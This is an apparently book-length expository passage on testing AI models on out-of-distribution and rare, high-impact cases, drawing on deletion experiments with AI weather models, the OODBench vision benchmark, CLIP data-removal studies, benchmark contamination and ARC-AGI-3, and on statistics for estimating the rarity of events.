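| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| noTC | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, 25% of the data | Failed to reach Category 5 |
| Rand | As many snapshots as for noTC, chosen at random from those without such pressures | About as good as Full |
| noWP | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific | In the Western Pacific, between noTC and Full |
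| noNA | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic | In the North Atlantic, between noTC and Full |

FourCastNet is trained partly to predict two steps ahead, so removing a strong storm from the training data also meant removing the two snapshots before it. Otherwise, the model would still have been trained to predict the storm.

Sun and colleagues trained five models on each set from different random weights, 25 in total. They tested each model on the 20 storms of 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which is how they defined Category 5. Each model made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions, so each training set produced 5,100 forecasts. They ran the test twice, with forecasts starting one day before each storm reached 988 hPa and then one day after.

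### What the models forecast

In September 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h within 24 hours. The Full and Rand models forecast this rapid strengthening about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every noTC forecast had the storm weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster who relied on noTC would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was wrong.

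The other storms gave similar results. When the forecasts started before a storm reached 988 hPa, the noTC models had some skill for about a day, until the real pressure approached that value. Then the storms in their forecasts nearly stopped strengthening. When a storm was already below 988 hPa at the start, the noTC models predicted that it would weaken. A few individual forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable and about to break down.

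The Full, Rand and noTC models performed similarly on everything else. The study's *Supporting Information* (2025) shows similar errors for large-scale winds and pressure patterns, both worldwide and in the tropics, and for the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. The models also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well. Paths depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. A tester who checked only average scores and storm paths would have found nothing wrong with noTC.

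### What each comparison rules out

The Full models' results show that the test storms were not simply too hard for FourCastNet. The Full models did underestimate the storms' strength, so the deletion explains only the part of noTC's error that exceeds theirs.

The noTC models also had a quarter less training data, which could have made them worse at everything. The Rand models had equally little data, with the same distribution over the seasons, and did about as well as Full. (They weren't an exact match in every other respect. Because Rand kept all the strong storms in a smaller set, those snapshots made up about a third of its data, compared with a quarter of Full's.)

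Training each version five times guards against an unlucky run, the problem that made single results on Camelyon17's test hospital unreliable. But the 5,100 forecasts per version still cover only 20 storms, and only four of those were in the North Atlantic.

Sun and colleagues also tested an explanation from physics. In a real cyclone, the force that pulls air towards the low pressure in the centre balances the forces that push it outwards:

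g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g gravity, and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. Storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation. Forecast storms violated it within about 200 km of the centre, but the violations were about as bad in the Full models as in noTC. They therefore can't be the main reason why only noTC failed, and forcing a model to satisfy the equation might not help with unseen storms.

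The noWP and noNA models show that removing strong storms from one region does much less harm than removing them everywhere. Each model predicted strengthening for all the storms tested in the region whose strong storms it had not trained on, and many of those forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, noWP did about as well as Full.

The two tests were not equally demanding. The Western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the deletions in noTC and the North Atlantic for only about 9%, so the noNA models were still trained on most of the world's strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues suggest that both versions may have done worse than Full because they had fewer strong storms to train on.

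### New in combination, not in pressure

The noTC training data contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them and Sun and colleagues had searched only the tropics for snapshots to delete. A histogram of pressure over the whole globe would have shown the Category 5 storms as in distribution. The same goes for wind. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues write in SIAM News that wind speeds as extreme as those of the missing cyclones also occur outside the tropics.

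The training data didn't show how these variables go together in a strong tropical cyclone. In the tropics, wind speed rises markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa. Between 40°N and 60°N the link is much looser, and low pressure often comes with light wind. The storms also get their energy differently, tropical cyclones from heat released by condensing water and storms outside the tropics from temperature contrasts between air masses. Comparing the training and test data one variable at a time would have missed the difference, as with the caged cats and the dogs on grass.

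Sun and colleagues conclude that a model can learn from storms elsewhere if those storms have similar dynamics. The evidence fits this conclusion but doesn't fully separate dynamics from latitude. Learning transferred between two ocean basins at the same latitudes but not from the middle latitudes to the tropics, where the effect of the Earth's rotation, the seasons and the surrounding weather also differ.

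### What deletion can't show

The experiment covers one model and one hazard. Training a single FourCastNet took about seven days on four high-end graphics processors, so the 25 models needed about 700 processor-days, and FourCastNet takes much less computation to train than newer models such as GraphCast. Each model had to be trained from scratch because a finished model has already learned from the storms that the test must exclude. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in the same basic way, but they call this speculation. They also say that models might be able to learn some other kinds of extreme weather from weaker examples.

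*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the inability to forecast gray swans among the known failures of AI weather models. However, it cites the cyclone study's result without replicating it, and three researchers worked on both papers.

A deleted case is also an artificial gray swan. Several Category 5 storms occur every year, so they were gray swans only for the noTC models. Sun and colleagues chose how far those models had to extrapolate, from 988 hPa to below 970 hPa. A real gray swan might exceed the record by much less than that, or by more.

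The noTC models may also have learned something false from the deletion. Sun and colleagues had to remove the 12 hours before each storm crossed 988 hPa, so no tropical storm in the remaining data crossed that threshold, even in favourable conditions. A natural record with none of the strongest storms would still show storms at 990 hPa strengthening at their true rate. A model trained on the cut record could learn that storms stop strengthening near 988 hPa, which is roughly what the noTC forecasts show. That would be a small concept shift in addition to the missing cases.

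The noWP models are somewhat reassuring because their data had the same artificial limit in the Western Pacific, yet they forecast storms there well past it. But their data also included storms in other oceans that exceeded the limit, while the noTC data had none, so the comparison can't show how much of noTC's failure came from the limit itself. Deleting storms at several different thresholds could help show this. If the forecasts always stalled just below the threshold used, even where many fairly strong storms remained, the limit would be a likely cause.

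Deletion can fail in the opposite way if it leaves near copies behind, as it did with the cubic crystals. The search for strong cyclones stopped at 30° latitude, so some that had already moved farther from the equator may have stayed in the noTC data. Such a leak would strengthen the conclusion here, because the models failed despite it, but it would have been a serious problem if they had succeeded.

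The insurers' camera company would face both risks. It would have to decide whether cars tilted on tow trucks count as overturned, and avoid deleting so many crash scenes that the training set also lost most of its fire engines and police cars. A control that deleted random images wouldn't reveal the second mistake, so a better one would delete the same number of crash scenes in which every vehicle is upright.

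### Dubai's rainfall and translocation

The success across ocean basins raises the possibility that when weather is unprecedented in one place, a global training set still contains similar weather from elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and other colleagues studied a real case, the rainfall in Dubai on 16 April 2024. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain that day, about a year and a half's worth. The floods caused insured losses of about US$3 billion.

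In ERA5, which averages rain over large areas, rainfall around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm there in the training data. Even so, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. GraphCast forecast over 40 mm eight days ahead. A third model, FuXi, predicted the right time and place but only about 25 mm five days ahead.

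A model could do this in two ways. With *extrapolation*, it learns from weaker storms near Dubai and predicts a stronger one. With *translocation*, it learns from storms in other regions that were at least as strong and had similar dynamics, and applies what it learned to Dubai.

The training data contained many storms that the model could use for translocation. Between 20°N and 50°N, storms of the same type had brought as much rain as the Dubai storm or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The northward wind and the humidity around Dubai were each near the top of their local range, and each had been as high before, but together they carried more moisture north than in any earlier case in the area. That combination had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

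To test which explanation was right, Sun and colleagues took the storms in the training data that resembled the 2024 event but occurred outside the Dubai area, and capped their rainfall at 30 mm in 12 hours. They left the local data for Dubai unchanged. They then trained the existing GraphCast further on this altered record, which is called *fine-tuning*. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. If GraphCast had been extrapolating from local storms, changing the rain elsewhere should have made no difference. The fine-tuned model still predicted the right wind and pressure pattern, and its average scores over 72 other start dates in 2024 hardly changed.

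This is good evidence that what GraphCast learns about rain elsewhere affects its forecasts for Dubai. It is weaker evidence about how the original model succeeded, because the experiment capped rainfall instead of deleting the storms. The altered record still contained powerful storms, but with falsely low rainfall, so the model may have learned to predict too little rain from such storms everywhere. A model that had never encountered them might have behaved differently. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an unambiguous test would require training GraphCast from scratch without those storms, which they considered too expensive. A cheaper addition would be to fine-tune a second GraphCast for just as long on the unaltered record, which would show how much of the drop comes from the cap and how much from fine-tuning itself.

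A separate test found no sign of extrapolation. The five heaviest rainfalls from similar storms in 2020–2023 each brought around 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts for them peaked between 30 and 60 mm, although its training data included even heavier rainfalls. A model that underestimates extremes within its training range by this much seems unlikely to extrapolate beyond it. But part of the error arises because these models blur small-scale detail, which lowers their forecast peaks for all heavy rain. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm at five days ahead to 44 mm at one day ahead, above the local record, so rarity alone can't explain why its earlier forecast was too low.

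The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) cautiously concludes that translocation may succeed when good analogues of a local record exist elsewhere. A local record is therefore not enough to make a case OOD for a global model. Climate scientists usually call an event unprecedented by comparing it with local statistics, but AI weather models often scale each variable by its global average and spread, so the search for precedents has to cover the whole training set.

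### Newer models on 178 cyclones

FourCastNet dates from 2022, and newer models may do better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones of Category 1 to 5. GenCast and FourCastNet 3 forecast the 125 storms from 2021–2023, and FGN and another version of GenCast forecast the 53 from 2025. Each model produces many forecasts per storm to represent uncertainty. The paper compared them with IFS-ENS, the physics-based forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

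The newer models were better at predicting where storms would go. FGN gave more probability to the observed positions than IFS-ENS did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that qualified for this comparison. GenCast did so for 78% of them, and its earlier version did so for 68% of the 106 qualifying storms from 2021–2023. But FGN and both versions of GenCast tended to underestimate peak winds early in the forecast.

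Chalumeau and colleagues removed no earlier storms and retrained no models, so these results can't be used to answer the question of the deletion experiment. They chose test years after each model's training period, so the test storms could not have been in the training data. Decades of other cyclones, including Category 5 storms, remained in that data, so the test mostly measures performance on new examples of a familiar kind. The greatest improvement was also in storm tracks, which the noTC models had predicted well without any strong tropical cyclones in training.

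Chalumeau and colleagues used the scores of IFS-ENS, which calculates the weather from physical equations instead of learning it from past storms, to judge how hard each group of storms was. If an AI model and IFS-ENS both do worse on a group, its storms are probably harder. If the AI model does worse on a group where IFS-ENS does better, the cause is more likely to be something about the model. The AI models mostly followed the pattern of IFS-ENS. The clear exception was FourCastNet 3. In 2021–2023, its track scores got steadily worse from Category 1 to Category 5, while those of IFS-ENS were worst at Category 2 and then improved.

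Having too few strong storms to learn from could explain that pattern in FourCastNet 3, but GenCast also trained on ERA5 and didn't show it. Chalumeau and colleagues found another possible trace of training data in the 2025 forecasts. Both AI models had trained first on ERA5 and then on a data set with stronger winds, yet the intensity of their storms stayed close to ERA5's. The researchers warn that this resemblance does not show that the training data caused it. To show that, someone would have to retrain the same model on different data.

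## What can be shown when the training data are unknown?

The wheat and cyclone experiments were possible because the researchers had the training data and could change them. Users of most commercial models can't run such experiments. Suppose the driving model's developers replace their own network with a commercial *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and answers in text. They still have their 1,000 sideways frames, but they can't measure how far the frames are from the new model's training data, or retrain the model without overturned vehicles, because the company that built it keeps the data secret.

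A second problem is that developers of such models collect hundreds of millions of images or more from the web, so a tester can hardly name an object that the data don't contain. The data may also include the test images themselves, or other pictures from the same websites. If the sideways frames came from news reports, for example, the model may have trained on the same photographs.

### How OODBench selects its cases

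Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, tried to build an OOD test for these models from ordinary objects. Since they couldn't assume that any category was missing from the training data, they defined OOD by how well a model has learned to connect an object with its name. An object counts as OOD if it is incidental to the scene, like a bottle in the background of a family photograph, or has an unusual form, like a cake-shaped skateboard.

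The pictures come from four public collections with labelled objects. COCO and LVIS contain everyday scenes, and nuScenes and Cityscapes contain street scenes filmed from cars. To find the OOD objects, Lin and colleagues used two *scoring models*, CLIP and BLIP-2, which rate how well text matches an image.

A scoring model of this kind learns to pick an image's real caption out of a list of random ones. With ideal training, its score for image *x* and caption *c* would be

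f*(x, c) = τ · log[p(x, c) / (p(x)p(c))] + b(x)

where τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information*, which is high when an image and a caption occur together much more often than chance would produce. A low score for "bottle" therefore means that the picture makes a caption about a bottle hardly any more likely.

A scoring model flags an object if its score is below 0.05, or if another category scores higher in the same image. Taken literally, the second condition would flag all but one of the labelled objects in every image, however easy they were to see. In practice, the threshold seems to account for most of the flagged objects. When Lin and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.005, the number of nuScenes questions about objects that both models flagged fell from 9,882 to 4,274. That number would hardly have changed if the second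 condition had been selecting most of the objects.

Objects that both models flag form the "hard" OOD set, and objects that only one flags form the "simple" set. Objects that neither flags serve as ID data. Lin and colleagues checked samples by hand and ended up with about 18,000 hard and 22,000 simple cases. They describe these as 40,000 image-category pairs, but 40,000 seems to be the number of questions, because they ask two questions about each pair and report 5,079 hard pairs and about 10,160 questions for COCO.

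### What the models scored

The two questions take the form "Does this image contain a bottle?" and "Does this image not contain a bottle?", so guessing is right 50% of the time. Lin and colleagues tested ten models.

| Model | ID accuracy | Hard OOD accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.79% | 63.22% | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.14% | 61.14% | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.81% | 60.68% | 24.1 |
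| InternVL2-8B | 90.93% | 59.05% | 31.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66% | 58.49% | 33.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.73% | 66.26% | 26.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.67% | 66.77% | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35% | 68.70% | 21.7 |
| Gemini | 91.12% | 63.54% | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 65.13% | 26.8 |

Most of the drops are between 20 and 30 points. Only two of the ten models, Gemini and GPT-4o, are closed, and all ten date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

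Larger models didn't reliably do better. In the Qwen2-VL family, the version with 2 billion parameters beat the one with 7 billion on the hard cases from three of the four collections, for example by 64.0% to 57.6% on nuScenes.

### What counted as missing from the training data

Lin and colleagues give three lines of evidence that these cases are OOD. They began with open models, whose developers have published their training data. Most of these models trained on COCO's training images, while the benchmark uses COCO's validation images. They therefore ran the same selection on the training images. For each pair of image and object selected, they searched all the text attached to that image in a model's training data, such as captions, conversations and detailed descriptions. They counted the pair as overlap if any of this text mentioned the object.

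A model passed if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its overlap was at most 5%. Of 50 models, 49 passed. Lin and colleagues calculated from this, with 95% confidence, that at least 89% of comparable models would pass. With a limit of 2%, only 27 passed, and the lower bound fell to 39%.

The count leaves out the images. Lin and colleagues included only models that had used COCO, so the models had trained on the collection that these pictures came from. A pair counted as missing when no text attached to that picture named the object. A bottle in the background of a photograph could therefore count as OOD even if a model had trained on that photograph and on a million captioned bottles elsewhere. The selection also makes low overlap almost automatic, because CLIP and BLIP-2 give low scores to objects that captions tend to leave out.

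The 89% figure also depends on treating the 50 models as independent, but they come from only 14 families in Lin and colleagues' list, and seven of the models are from one family. Models in a family often share training data. If each family passed or failed as a whole, the sample size would be 14, and 13 passes out of 14 would give a lower bound of about 66%.

Only two of the ten models in the table, InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B, were among the 50. The claim about the other eight depends on their resemblance to models whose data Lin and colleagues could check.

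### Two halves of one collection

To apply this result to the benchmark itself, Lin and colleagues had to show that the pairs from COCO's training images resemble those from its validation images. They compared the two sets with MMD, a kernel-based distance, using features from an image network that had not been trained on COCO's labels. The 95% interval for MMD² was 1.84 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.21 × 10⁻⁴. When they split the training pairs at random, 95% of the splits gave values below 4.47 × 10⁻⁴. The two sets therefore differed no more than two random halves of the training pairs might.

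This is good evidence that the two sets are alike, which is unsurprising because both come from applying the same filter to parts of the same collection. But the comparison covers only COCO, and it compares OODBench with another set of selected pairs, not with any model's training data as a whole. If anything, it counts against the OOD claim, because the benchmark's COCO pictures closely resemble pictures from a collection that the models trained on. The claim can then rest only on a change in frequencies, since the test gathers incidental objects in one place, and on a lack of text that names them.

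### A drop that the selection builds in

Lin and colleagues had only the scores for closed models. They shuffled the ID and OOD labels 2,000 times for GPT-4o and Gemini, and no shuffle produced a score drop as large as the real one. They also found that the two models' drops were similar in size to those of InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B, and concluded that closed models respond to the data as open models respond to OOD data.

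The shuffling rules out chance as the explanation, but the drop would appear even without any shift. Suppose a tester takes 10,000 labelled objects from a model's own training distribution, 8,000 large and 2,000 tiny. The model recognises 95% of the large ones and 60% of the tiny ones. CLIP and BLIP-2 also have trouble with tiny objects, and they flag 1,800 of these and 200 large ones. On the flagged objects, the model scores

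(1,800 × 60% + 200 × 95%) / 2,000 = 63.5%

and on the rest it scores about 94%. That is a 31-point gap, and every object came from the same pool.

ImageNet-A had the same problem, because it was built from images that a reference model got wrong. OODBench is a milder case, because it selects images by low scores instead of errors and the scoring models are not among the ten tested. But LLaVA-NeXT uses a version of CLIP to process images, so it probably shares some of CLIP's weaknesses.

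The circularity is clearer in the choice of how many scoring models to use. Lin and colleagues tried one to four. The tested models did best on the set selected with one scorer, much worse with two, and mostly somewhat better again with three. Lin and colleagues chose two partly because they took the lower scores as a sign that the set was closer to what is OOD for large models. That assumes that OOD data produce low scores, which the benchmark was supposed to test.

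They also replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other scoring models, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the COCO cases changed by at most 2.2 points. The result therefore doesn't depend on one scorer's peculiarities. But all four scorers were trained to match pictures with text, so they would all tend to give low scores to things that people don't mention.

### Hard objects or unfamiliar ones

Lin and colleagues considered whether their cases were merely hard. They used an object detector, YOLOv8, to collect 2,641 COCO objects that were difficult for it. Only 206 of OODBench's 5,079 hard COCO pairs were among them, or about 4% (misprinted in the paper as 0.0406%). The two sets also affected models differently. The detector's hard objects lowered accuracy by 6 to 33 points, depending on the model, and OODBench's hard COCO pairs lowered it by 12 to 28. Models with larger drops on one set tended to have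 smaller drops on the other, with a correlation of −0.65 across nine models.

This shows that OODBench's cases are not the ones that are hard for YOLOv8, but they could be hard for another reason. YOLOv8 rated only the objects it detected, so its list could not include objects that were too small or too well hidden for it to detect.

The LVIS results make this a serious possibility. All ten models scored below 50% on the hard LVIS cases, and GPT-4o scored 41.69%. Guessing would score about 50%, but a model that overlooks an object and answers both questions consistently gets both wrong. Both wrong labels and tiny or hidden objects would produce such scores.

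A fairer comparison would match the cases for difficulty. A tester could pair each bottle that the scoring models flagged with an unflagged bottle that is the same size and equally hidden. LVIS includes object outlines, so at least size is easy to match. If the gap disappeared, size and visibility would explain it.

Difficulty alone can cause drops this large. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether ID images contained a given kind of object, and then how many they contained. It answered 94.84% of the presence questions correctly, but only 48.26% of the counting questions. Switching to the hard OOD images lowered its accuracy on the presence questions by much less, to 76.38%.

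All four image collections have been public, with their labels, since 2020 or earlier, so the developers of GPT-4o and Gemini may have trained on some of the benchmark's own pictures. If they did, those pictures were in distribution, and the models got them wrong because they were difficult. I think OODBench is better evidence that models overlook incidental objects than that they fail out of distribution. Overlooking such objects is still an important weakness in a car, where one of them may be a child at the edge of the frame.

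### Removing pictures from CLIP's training data

For an open model, researchers can test the effect of familiar training data directly. Two studies did this with CLIP, which does well on ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of ImageNet's categories) and ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions of them). Both sets are meant to be OOD for models trained on ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP's training data come from the web, which is full of drawings.

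Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. It contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no similar picture in LAION, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

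That correlation could arise because common motifs are also easier to recognise, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images and retrained. They first cut LAION to 199 million images by deleting redundant ones. Then, for each test image, they found the nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that neighbour was. The remaining dataset was still very large, but no closer to the test images than ImageNet is.

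When near copies of the test images were deleted from the training data, CLIP's accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so near copies did not explain most of its success. Deleting the near copies for six test sets at once removed only about 6% of the collection and left 187 million images.

A follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes *sample contamination*, where the training data contain copies of test examples, from *domain contamination*, where they contain other examples of the same kind. Deleting every picture that resembles a particular sketch of a dog leaves millions of other sketches. By the paper's strictest count, LAION contained about 16 million renditions before the 2023 deletion and about 12 million after it.

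To remove the whole style, they labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture kept fine texture. They then trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION images and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images assigned to a class belonged to it. The classifiers produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. Nearly two-thirds of the collection was discarded as ambiguous.

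When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on LAION-Natural alone, it did markedly worse on renditions. They conclude that much of its apparent OOD ability came from having trained on renditions. (LAION-Natural has less than a third as many images as the full set, so the relevant comparison is with a model that trained on equally many unfiltered images, like the Rand models in the cyclone study.)

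When the classifier was tested on held-out LAION images, 95% of those it accepted as natural were natural, so nearly 3 million of the 57 million images it kept for training may not be. Any renditions among them would have helped CLIP, which makes its poor results more convincing.

The two studies are consistent. CLIP could recognise a new sketch without having trained on a near copy of it, but it relied heavily on the other sketches in its training data. The 2023 study alone would have suggested that CLIP generalises to an unfamiliar style, but CLIP had already seen that style in training. The equivalent mistake with the sideways frames would be to delete copies of the 1,000 test pictures but leave thousands of pictures of other overturned lorries in the training data.

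### Dated, private and reworded tests

Nobody outside the company can run such an experiment on a closed language model. Testers instead look for material that the model can't have trained on, or for signs that it has trained on the test set.

One approach is to use questions written after the model's *training cutoff*, the date of its most recent training data. That data can't contain copies of them, but developers may continue training after the date they announce, and a model with a search tool may find the answers online. Newer questions may also be harder. Suppose a model scores 80% on questions from before its cutoff and 60% on later ones, while a second model, whose cutoff is after both sets were written, scores 85% and 83%. The second model's scores suggest that the later questions are only about 2 points harder, so most of the first model's 20-point gap needs another explanation.

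A test released after a model's training cutoff can still contain items that were published before the cutoff. ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar games, came out in March 2026, but three of its games were already public for development by December 2025, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). A model with a cutoff in January 2026 could have trained on those three games and learned the format from them.

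Keeping a test set private prevents copying for longer. In a "semi-private" set, the organisers run the tests themselves, but to test a closed model they have to send the tasks to its owner's computers. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the best models scored 3.0% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made of puzzles on coloured grids. OpenAI's o3, one of those models, scored 53.0% on the semi-private tasks of its predecessor, ARC-AGI-1. Both sets were unpublished, so secrecy can't account for the difference of 50 points. The newer puzzles may have been harder, less familiar or both. The organisers regard scores below 5% as mostly noise.

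The driving model's developers could combine the two approaches by photographing newly overturned vehicles themselves and never publishing the pictures. This would rule out sample contamination but not domain contamination, because the model may have trained on thousands of news photographs of other overturned lorries.

Testers can also reword a public question, for example by changing the names and numbers in a mathematics problem. If a model has memorised the answer, its score should drop on the new version. But models can be sensitive to wording for other reasons. When Lin and colleagues added a request to break down the information step by step, GPT-4o's accuracy on the ID images fell from 91.95% to 78.13%, although the images and the correct answers were the same. Gemini's accuracy on the hard OOD images rose from 63.54% to 73.45%, and neither change is evidence about contamination.

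Rewording a question can also cause scoring errors. When asked "Does this image not contain a book?" about a picture that did contain one, GPT-4o answered, "No, the image does not contain a book." Lin and colleagues scored answers by looking for "yes" or "no", so this wrong answer counts as correct under their rule.

Contamination tests check for traces of the test set in the training data or the model. Lin and colleagues' overlap count is a recent example, but it works only when the training data are open. With a closed model, a tester can use the order of the questions if the company reveals the probabilities that the model assigns to text. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the test file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than random ones. A permutation test can show whether it does. A negative result is much less informative,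 because the model may have trained on the questions in another order or in translation.

### What the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores can't show

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a low score can become outdated. Its games are played on a 64 × 64 grid without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels recombine the same rules into harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls it the first major change of format since the series began in 2019. According to *Schema* (2026), the benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones for competitions.

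The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all the environments, while the best of the leading AI systems, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in March 2026. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The September score was obtained with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that shows the game to a model and carries out its moves.

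A low score describes particular models at a particular time, which is another reason not to define OOD by failure.

The percentages also depend on how efficiently a model plays, so they are not shares of games solved. *Schema* gives a formula that weights each level in proportion to its number and gives only partial credit to a player who needs more actions than a person. The credit for a completed level is (h/a)², where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the model used, with a cap for very efficient play. A model that completes every level of a game with twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%, and would score 100% if it used only as many actions as the baseline.

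The score also depends on the harness. On the day of the 62.7% result, the foundation also reported 99.9% for Astra on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long game. Both results came from the same model, so further training doesn't explain the 37-point difference.

Astra may have succeeded because it became better at working out unfamiliar rules in general, or because OpenAI built many similar grid games, using the public ones as a guide, and trained Astra on them. Both explanations predict a high score on the semi-private games, which would be new to the model either way. Keeping games private prevents sample contamination, but the public games are enough to allow domain contamination.

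Comparing Astra's scores on the public and semi-private games could reveal that it had memorised the public ones, but not that it had trained on similar games, because such training would help equally with both. A test in an entirely new format would be more informative, until developers began to train for it too. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train two versions of the model, one with grid games in its training data and one without, and no one else could do this.

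## How can a test case be shown to be rare and high in impact?

A grid game can be entirely new to a model without being high in impact, because nobody gets hurt when the model loses. Even if the driving model's developers have shown that the model makes errors on their sideways frames because the frames are unfamiliar, they still need evidence that such cases are rare and high in impact. The model's 70% score isn't evidence of either, because it would be the same if there were an overturned lorry on every street, or if hitting one did no harm.

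### Counting rare cases

The most direct evidence of rarity is a *base rate*, the number of cases in an operating record divided by the amount of operation the record covers. For example, a road authority's incident logs and traffic counts might show that drivers encounter an overturned vehicle on one drive in 20,000.

How rare a test case appears depends on whether the developers count accidents or encounters. Encounters matter more for a driving model, and a rare accident can produce many of them, because hundreds of cars can come across one overturned lorry before the police close the road. The record should also come from roads like the ones the cars will use, since strong winds overturn more lorries on exposed bridges than in city streets.

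For natural hazards, people usually state rarity as a *return period*, the average time between events of at least a given size. If the yearly probability is p, the return period is 1/p years, so a "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year. If years are independent and the climate is stable, the chance of at least one such flood in n years is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which is 26% for 30 years. The training data for the cyclone experiment covered the 37 years from 1979 to 2015. A record of that length has a 69% chance of containing no 100-year event at a given place, so absence from the training data is weak evidence that an event is rarer than that.

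An event may also exceed every value in the training record, as the Dubai rainfall did locally. The model then had no local example as extreme, but this is weaker evidence of rarity than people may expect. If 38 years are independent and follow the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest value, so the 38th has a 1 in 38 chance of breaking the record of the first 37. Among 1,000 weather stations with records of that length, about 26 would set a new record in an average year. A tester who searches the world for broken records will therefore find some. Breaking a record by a wide margin, as in Dubai, suggests a longer return period, but converting the margin into years requires assuming how quickly the probability of larger values falls.

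### When the record contains no case

If the developers find no overturned vehicles in their own footage, that limits how large the probability of encountering one can plausibly be, but doesn't make it zero.

Let p be the probability of the event in one trial. The probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

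(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it works well when n is above about 30. For a 99% bound, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

Applied to 1,000,000 training frames, the rule gives an upper bound of 3 sideways frames per million. But the frames are not independent trials. If they come from 2,000 drives of 500 frames each, a car that meets an overturned lorry may film it in 100 frames in a row. The sound calculation uses the 2,000 drives, and the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15% of drives. If each encounter fills 100 of a drive's 500 frames, that allows up to 300 sideways frames per million, 100 times as many as the first calculation suggested. (Even drives may be too small a unit if most of them took place in the same city in the same dry month.)

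Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how many patients the investigators studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for the effect. Developers who search their footage for the tag "overturned vehicle" will find nothing if the annotators had no such tag, even if the footage shows an overturned vehicle.

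The result is also an upper bound, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using this bound as the frequency of an unobserved side effect can make the effect look more common than it is. If the true rate is one drive in 20,000, the bound of 0.15% is 30 times too high. To lower the bound to one in 20,000, the developers would need 60,000 drives without an overturned vehicle, but at the true rate they should expect to see about three in that many drives. Public accident records are therefore more useful than the developers' own footage for showing how rare the case is.

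### From harm to risk

Showing high impact also requires records of harm, such as police or insurance reports of what happened when drivers failed to stop for an overturned vehicle. The relevant harm is the damage caused by a wrong answer, which may be much less than the damage from the original accident. For example, failing to detect a burning lorry behind a crash barrier does no harm if the car was never going to hit it.

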